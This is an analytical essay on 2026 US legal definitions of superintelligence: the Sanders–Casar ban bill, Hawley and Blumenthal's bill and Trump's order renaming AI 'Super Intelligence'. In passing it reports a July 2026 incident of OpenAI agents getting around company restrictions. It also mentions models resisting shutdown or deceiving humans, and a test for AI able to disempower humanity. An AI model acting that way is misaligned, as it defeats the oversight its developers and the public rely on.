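Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban ASI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

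The sponsors described the banned machines in different ways during September. The earliest wording is in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses different wording, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a later version.

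| Text | Required ability | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | "match or exceed" human performance | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Press release, 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | not stated |
| Definition quoted by Common Dreams, 23 September | "exceeds" human performance | "most domains" |

The summary's wording closely follows S. 2938, including the phrase about systems that someone could easily modify. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires three characteristics together, while the summary requires only the ability, and over "a broad range" of tasks instead of "most".

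Suppose intellectual work is divided into 100 domains, and a machine is ahead of humans in 30, level with them in 30 and behind in 40. It matches or exceeds them in 60 domains, which is most of them and surely a broad range, so it meets the summary's definition. It doesn't meet the later definition, because it exceeds them in only 30. A machine level with humans in all 100 would be the standard example of an AGI. It would be banned as a superintelligence under the summary's definition but not under the later one, at least on grounds of ability.

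Judges would apply the text of the bill, S. 5493, not the sponsors' descriptions. The later wording is probably the better guide to that text, because the Associated Press, which received it before its release, also reported "exceeds" in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Neither wording specifies which humans the machine must surpass or by how much. If the standard is a typical adult, a machine could exceed human performance in most domains while specialists still outperformed it in all of them.

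### A separate test for power

A system that fell short of humans in most fields could still be an ASI under the bill. The summary also covers systems that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and counts overthrowing or undermining the US government as one way to do this. The version of 23 September also covers systems that could destroy humanity, but it mentions only "overthrowing the federal government", not undermining it.

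This test concerns power rather than general intelligence. A program might be very bad at law, novels and most of the sciences but good enough at designing viruses to kill most people. It would not be superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's, but the sponsors have an obvious reason to ban it. Their test resembles the proposal to talk about "takeover-capable AI", except that they have kept the word "superintelligence".

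Whether a system passes depends partly on its surroundings, such as its access to laboratories and bank accounts, and the summary doesn't specify which to assume. Nobody can run the full test. Evaluators can test for parts of the ability, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a weapon, but then they have to judge whether those parts add up to the full ability.

Dropping "undermining" was an improvement. A program that mass-produces false rumours could be said to undermine a government, but it could hardly disempower humanity. Even overthrowing the US government would not by itself disempower humanity, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

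### Whether the ban would cover today's models

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the bill would apply to existing systems. It points to a provision that would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes others, such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

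Reason then cites the sponsors' own announcement of the bill, in which they claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as characteristics, so if the sponsors are right, it would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models.

A developer could dispute the sponsors' claim in court, since a press release does not prove what a model can do. Other evidence for the claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reason cites its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research.

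The penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, people are reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk. A company that knew its model might have a banned characteristic would be taking that risk just by keeping the model, so vague wording would expose more companies to prosecution.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but this does not answer Reason's point about the most capable models. The sponsors may not want to answer it, because stopping some existing systems seems to be part of their purpose. Sanders' office cited an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around the company's restrictions, and Casar called on Congress to immediately ban systems "too powerful to control".

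The summary offers a way to keep some models. The new department would supervise the destruction only of superintelligence itself, and for other models it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might train a model to stop resisting shutdown, but it is harder to see how it could remove the ability to do AI research and leave the model good at programming.

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) goes further than Reason and claims that a ban on AI "equal to or exceeding human capabilities" could cover the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. This omits the requirement that the capabilities span a broad range of domains, which a phone's calculator does not meet because it exceeds human performance only at arithmetic.

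Townhall also argues that Sanders fell for the companies' marketing, since warnings of catastrophe make a product sound powerful. Bender and Hanna make the same charge from the opposite end of politics. The charge fits this bill badly, because the bill threatened AI companies with dissolution and some of their own employees endorsed the ban. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind gave the Associated Press statements of support.

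Other critics object to the ban more than to the definition. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition for deciding when a model has reached superintelligence. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a legal definition almost a year earlier, but Raus is right that it came without a test. Enforcing existing laws works for harms that a court can deal with afterwards. A court presumably could not deal with a machine that had already disempowered humanity, so Raus's proposal is adequate only if the sponsors are wrong about the danger.

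The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026), called a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" too broad, though he found parts of the bill "defensible". His objection to permanence does not apply to the petition, because its prohibition could end. Sanders accepts that dealing with the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not they were reached.

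### An executive order that renames all AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. Under the order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

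The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls "artificial intelligence", so the two terms cover the same systems. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The order adds no standard of ability to this definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

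The order justifies the new term by saying that it "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. It argues that frontier systems do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they extend human creativity and achieve what was previously impossible. These claims may justify an impressive name for frontier systems, but the definition also includes old and simple systems.

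Trump's own explanation was mostly about the word "artificial". He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that it makes the technology "sound fake", and later compared it to "fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that on the day he signed the order he called the technology "not artificial" but "very powerful". "Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. Whatever the government calls it, AI is artificial in the second sense.

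Hindustan Times suggests that another motive was to improve the public's opinion of AI, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. This is an inference, since the order does not mention public opinion. But the president was open about choosing the word for its effect on listeners, so the evidence of rhetorical use is much stronger here than for most of the companies.

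Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact that reflects the capabilities the order describes. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still cited the definition in the existing statute. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since he only had to send it to the president.

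That definition is hard to write. If it covers all AI, "super" adds nothing. If it covers only the most capable systems, agencies will need another word for the rest, and the order bars them from using the obvious one. Mondaq expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council, but that speech was mainly about who should regulate the technology and offers little help in deciding which systems count as "super".

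### Two vocabularies

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded with his own order, which directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". People who work with both governments will have to keep track of two names for the same systems. Mondaq warns that federal terms may also diverge from those in international standards and in companies' compliance programmes.

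Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected to how widely the order applies the word. He wrote on 1 December that from the next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a large language model close to or above "the high bar of super intelligence". He did not say where the bar is. Because his exception includes models "close to" the bar, it would also let Congress call a model SI before it was superintelligent.

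Officials have mostly complied, according to Giella, but not consistently. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed for one of its offices have "AI" in their names, including MAESTRO, whose full name begins "Multi-agent AI Expert". The National Institute of Standards and Technology retitled a page from 2017, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The page covers research, testing and standards, which is typical of a page about AI.

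Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns of confusion with the scientific term, a confusion that had already begun. In his speech of 22 September, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The next day Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and Casar attacked the president for wanting to encourage something that could kill countless people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the council the United States rejected any global "scheme of control for superintelligence". He may have meant AI in general, which would restate a familiar policy against global regulation, or machines far beyond human ability, which would mean rejecting international control of the systems that Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit.

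By December Trump had added a caution. "Sometimes it might be too super," he told reporters, according to Giella. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

### An uneven model and a spam filter

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to two example machines. The first is a hypothetical model, much like the best models of late 2026, that surpasses every human at mathematics and programming but does no better than chance at judging which research proposals are worth pursuing. The second is a spam filter that has learned from examples to recognise junk mail.

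| Text | Is the uneven model superintelligent? | Is the spam filter? | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | perhaps | no | what officials report to Congress |
| 2025 petition | no | no | whether the signatories want it prohibited |
| Sanders–Casar bill | perhaps, and it may be illegal even if not | no | a ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Executive Order 14434 | yes | yes | which word federal agencies use |

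The petition's definition is the clearest to apply to the uneven model, which does not meet it. The definition requires a machine to outperform all humans, and experienced researchers judge proposals better than the model does. "Essentially all" allows some exceptions, but choosing what to investigate is too important a part of intellectual work to count as one.

Under the two bills, the answer depends on the model's other abilities and on which humans are the standard. Mathematics and programming alone are not "most domains". If the model also matches humans at most other work, it meets the ability condition in S. 2938 and the definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, but not their later definition, which requires it to exceed humans. Its weakness at judging research may not count against it. Most adults know nothing about AI safety research and would presumably have to guess between two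 proposals, so the model matches a typical person on this task and does worse only than experts. To be an ASI under S. 2938, it must also be able to work alone for long periods and be a plausible threat to human control.

Poor judgement might not exempt the model from the ban on precursor characteristics either. Suppose a research project takes ten days, one to choose an experiment and nine to program and run it. If the model cuts the nine days to one and a person still chooses the experiment, the project takes two days and research goes five times faster. The developer could argue that the model has not "automated" research, because a person makes the most important decision, but would find it much harder to deny that the model "greatly accelerates" research. The developer might then face prison over a model that the petition's signatories would not call superintelligent.

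The spam filter meets the statutory definition of AI because people give it an objective and it makes decisions that affect an inbox, which is a virtual environment. Hawley and Blumenthal define AI in much the same words. Their definition requires a system to take in its surroundings, build a model of them by automated analysis and use the model to choose between options. A filter that learns from examples does all of this with email. It is therefore AI but nowhere near ASI under their bill, yet it counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order.

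A spam filter is not a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill, because it can do only one thing. The bill's list of precursor characteristics gives slightly more support to Townhall's worry about everyday software. The list includes a system modifying its own functions, which could describe the many filters that adjust themselves whenever a user marks a message as junk. The requirement that a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence ought to exclude these filters, since further learning only makes them better at filtering. Still, a narrower description of the characteristic would spare a court from having to decide.
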